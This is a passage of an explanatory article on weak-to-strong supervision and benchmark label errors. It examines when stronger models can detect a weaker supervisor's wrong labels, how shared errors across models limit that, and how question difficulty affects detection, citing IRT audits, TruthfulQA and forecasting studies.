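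The decline in copying may also be small under ordinary training. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), plain training on the supervisor's labels produced agreement with the supervisor of 0.90 for smaller students and 0.87 for larger ones. Agreement fell further only with methods designed to encourage independence. Burns and colleagues tried one such method, which rewards a student for confidence in its own answers even when they contradict the labels. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, it raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a research group, tested several such methods on open models and found possible signs of consistent improvement only with a version of this one.

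More recent results depend heavily on the method and the data. In 2026, Anthropic used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion on a set of chat data. Two human researchers spent a week improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude models then worked for another five days and recovered 97%. According to The Decoder, the improvement disappeared in production. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that when the data changes between training and testing, the student often does worse than its supervisors. A high d on one set of questions may therefore not carry over to another.

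### Labels that stronger models increasingly reject

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel looked for labels that stronger models reject more often than weaker ones do. They collected the answers of 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. The Stanford team that flagged suspect questions in nine benchmarks looked for the same pattern.

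Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and how the chance of a correct answer changes with ability. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted one curve in which the chance of matching the label rises toward 1 as a model's ability increases, and another in which it falls toward 0. They flagged the item if the falling curve fitted the models' answers better.

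The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could analyse. GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels, excluding items where either answer was acceptable. It made these judgements after reading other models' arguments for and against each label, and people reviewed only some of the results. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, though removing it barely changed the ranking. A misconception shared by most strong models could still have led both the method and GPT-5.4 to treat a correct label as wrong.

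In Land and Bikel's simpler rankings, disagreement from stronger models was better evidence of a wrong label, as one would expect if f falls with ability. When they ranked items by how many of all 114 models rejected the label, 73.5% of the top 200 labels were wrong. When they counted only the ten most able models, 91.5% were wrong.

Most of the flagged items concern which of two or more answers is better. Only 32 came from the three benchmarks of factual or mathematical multiple-choice questions, or about 0.5% of the roughly 6,300 such questions analysed. Six of those were in GPQA Diamond:

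| Subject | Recorded answer | Answer that stronger models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to model how a drug molecule binds | Predict its likely forms by computer and test them in the laboratory | Analyse all forms and prioritise by their physical and chemical properties |
| Common causes of hard-to-spot errors in genomics | Two of the four listed | Those two and one more |
| Ratio of silicon atoms in two stars | About 12.6 | About 3.9 |
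| Which molecule has a certain symmetry (C3h) | A large molecule of fused rings | Triisopropyl borate |
| What appears first in an experiment with mouse embryos | A red signal in the cytoplasm | A green signal overlapping the red one |
| Product of a Cope rearrangement | One form of a two-ring compound | Another form of the same compound |

Land and Bikel treat all six as false alarms, in which stronger models converged on a plausible wrong option while weaker ones guessed almost at random. The symmetry question fits this reading because triisopropyl borate has side groups that rotate, so its symmetry depends on their positions, whereas the fused rings in the recorded answer are rigid.

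The other cases are less clear. Land and Bikel assumed GPQA's labels were right, because judging them requires expertise, and had no experts check the six. The drug and genomics questions depend partly on judgements about good practice, so more than one answer may be defensible. The star question has a numerical answer that an astronomer could recalculate. Greater ability raises d if the key is wrong and f if the stronger models share a mistake.

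A high score doesn't guarantee that a model will reject wrong labels. Skywork-Reward V2, which scores well on one of the preference benchmarks, matched the label on 78% of the suspected errors, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark's data in training or overfit to its labels. Either would make the capability gap look wider while lowering the detectable share.

### Errors that models share

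A stronger model can't detect a supervisor's wrong labels on questions it also gets wrong, and language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on MMLU in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking wrong options at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed even more often in these cases, including pairs from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

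Wrong answer keys inflate these figures, because two models that both answer a miskeyed question correctly are counted as sharing an error. The most accurate model in the MMLU comparison missed about 12% of the questions. If 1.42% of MMLU's keys are wrong, as Gema and colleagues' sample suggests, up to about one in nine of that model's apparent errors could be correct answers. The proportion would be smaller for weaker models, which make more real mistakes, so wrong keys could explain part of the trend Kim and colleagues found.

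Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* shows how hard it is to tell a wrong label from an error that models share. It lists a constitutional law question, about how many signatures a new candidate must collect, on which none of the 71 models matched the answer key. The key is D, but five of the six model answers shown are B. This could mean either that the key is wrong or that almost every model misunderstands the law.

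Most errors that models share are probably the models' mistakes rather than wrong labels. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the answer key for a set of questions asking for rough numerical estimates and flagged 5.5% of them as possible label errors. Removing those questions changed the models' average error by only 5.3%.

Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared those of similar accuracy from different developers. That similarity is a concern if a company uses one leading model to check another, but the finding is less relevant when a strong model checks a much weaker supervisor.

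Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured both situations. Their models judged which of several pairs of chatbot answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, while the correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was only 0.07. With their average accuracies, the formula for shared errors gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

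| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Checking model's accuracy | Error correlation | d | Detectably wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model | 66% | 89% | 0.07 | 86% | 29% |
| Another leading model | 89% | 89% | 0.42 | 52% | 6% |

When the gap is wider, more labels are wrong and each wrong label is more likely to be detected. These figures come from preference judgements and may not apply to factual questions, but they suggest that the detectable share need not fall as the best models become more similar, provided the supervisor is far behind them.

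Choosing a supervisor from a different model family helps less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models using classifiers that read true-or-false judgements from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly. The models' error rates affected this overlap more than the change in correlation did.

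A larger gap doesn't always help a model recognise another's errors, either. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how unlikely the words of one model's answer were according to a second model that read it. On MMLU, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well whatever the gap in accuracy between the models. A stronger second model did help on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without multiple-choice options. All the models were small (at most 8 billion parameters), and reading an answer is a different task from producing one, so the result is only indirect evidence about d.

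Consulting many models can raise d only through questions that at least one of them answers correctly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. If one of those models supplied labels with an error rate of 30%, none of the others could have a d above about 83%. On GPQA Diamond questions without the multiple-choice options, all the models failed the same 12.7%. Some of these apparent failures may be due to errors in the answer keys.

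Shared errors also distort estimates of the error rate. Suppose an auditor treats the strong model's answers as correct and uses them to mark the 70% supervisor from the first example. On true-or-false questions, the supervisor would match the 80% model on 74% of questions, including 12% that both get wrong. Its measured error rate would be 26%, although its true rate is 30%. With the 90% model, the measured rate would be 28%. Kim and colleagues found this bias when they used one model to mark others less accurate than itself.

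### Misconceptions learned from text

Models and people can share errors because models learn from what people write. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?" The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

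A program that has learned to predict text well will also be good at predicting the false statements common in that text. On questions where labellers hold a popular misconception, a more capable model could therefore have a lower d than a weaker one.

The 2021 result overstates how common this is. Lin and colleagues dropped many of the questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly, which skewed the test towards questions that the model got wrong. The models tested were also plain text predictors, without the later training that developers use to make chatbots more accurate. Current models are trained on corrections to many popular misconceptions as well as the misconceptions. The problem is more likely to persist where the sources are wrong, as with the Wikipedia errors that could affect SimpleQA.

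### Why harder questions can raise e and lower d

On a fixed set of questions, d will usually rise as the model improves. But developers also move on to harder questions, which affect both quantities. The supervisor makes more mistakes, so e rises, and the strong model also approaches the limit of its ability, so it knows the right answer to fewer of the wrongly labelled questions. The figures below are invented to show the pattern:

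| Questions | Supervisor right | Strong model right | Both right | e | d | Detectably wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99.5% | 97.8% | 2% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Moderate | 70% | 90% | 66% | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Hard | 30% | 45% | 22% | 70% | 33% | 23% |
| Very hard | 5% | 10% | 3% | 95% | 7% | 7% |

Detectable errors are most common on questions that are too hard for the supervisor but not for the model. On easy questions there are few errors to detect, and on very hard ones the model rarely has a better answer than the supervisor.

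GPQA Diamond and the virology test show the same contrast. From the ranges given earlier, d is at least 93% for the best model against non-experts on Diamond, but at most about 56% for o3 against the virologists.

How test builders choose questions can hide this pattern, which may be why d hardly varied between strong and weak models in HLE-Verified. Comparing d across models is more informative when the wrong labels come from an ordinary sample of questions.

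Forecasts are a useful test of how models behave when no one can yet confirm the answer, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Agreement among the three models before the outcomes were known would therefore have been weak evidence that they were right.

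Auditors can measure neither e nor d for a question that stays unsettled, such as one that depends on an unrepeated experiment. The label may be wrong and a stronger model may have the right answer, but auditors have nothing to check either against. The stronger model's answers would not settle such questions, including some in HLE-Verified's uncertain group, unless it could also supply evidence that people could check.
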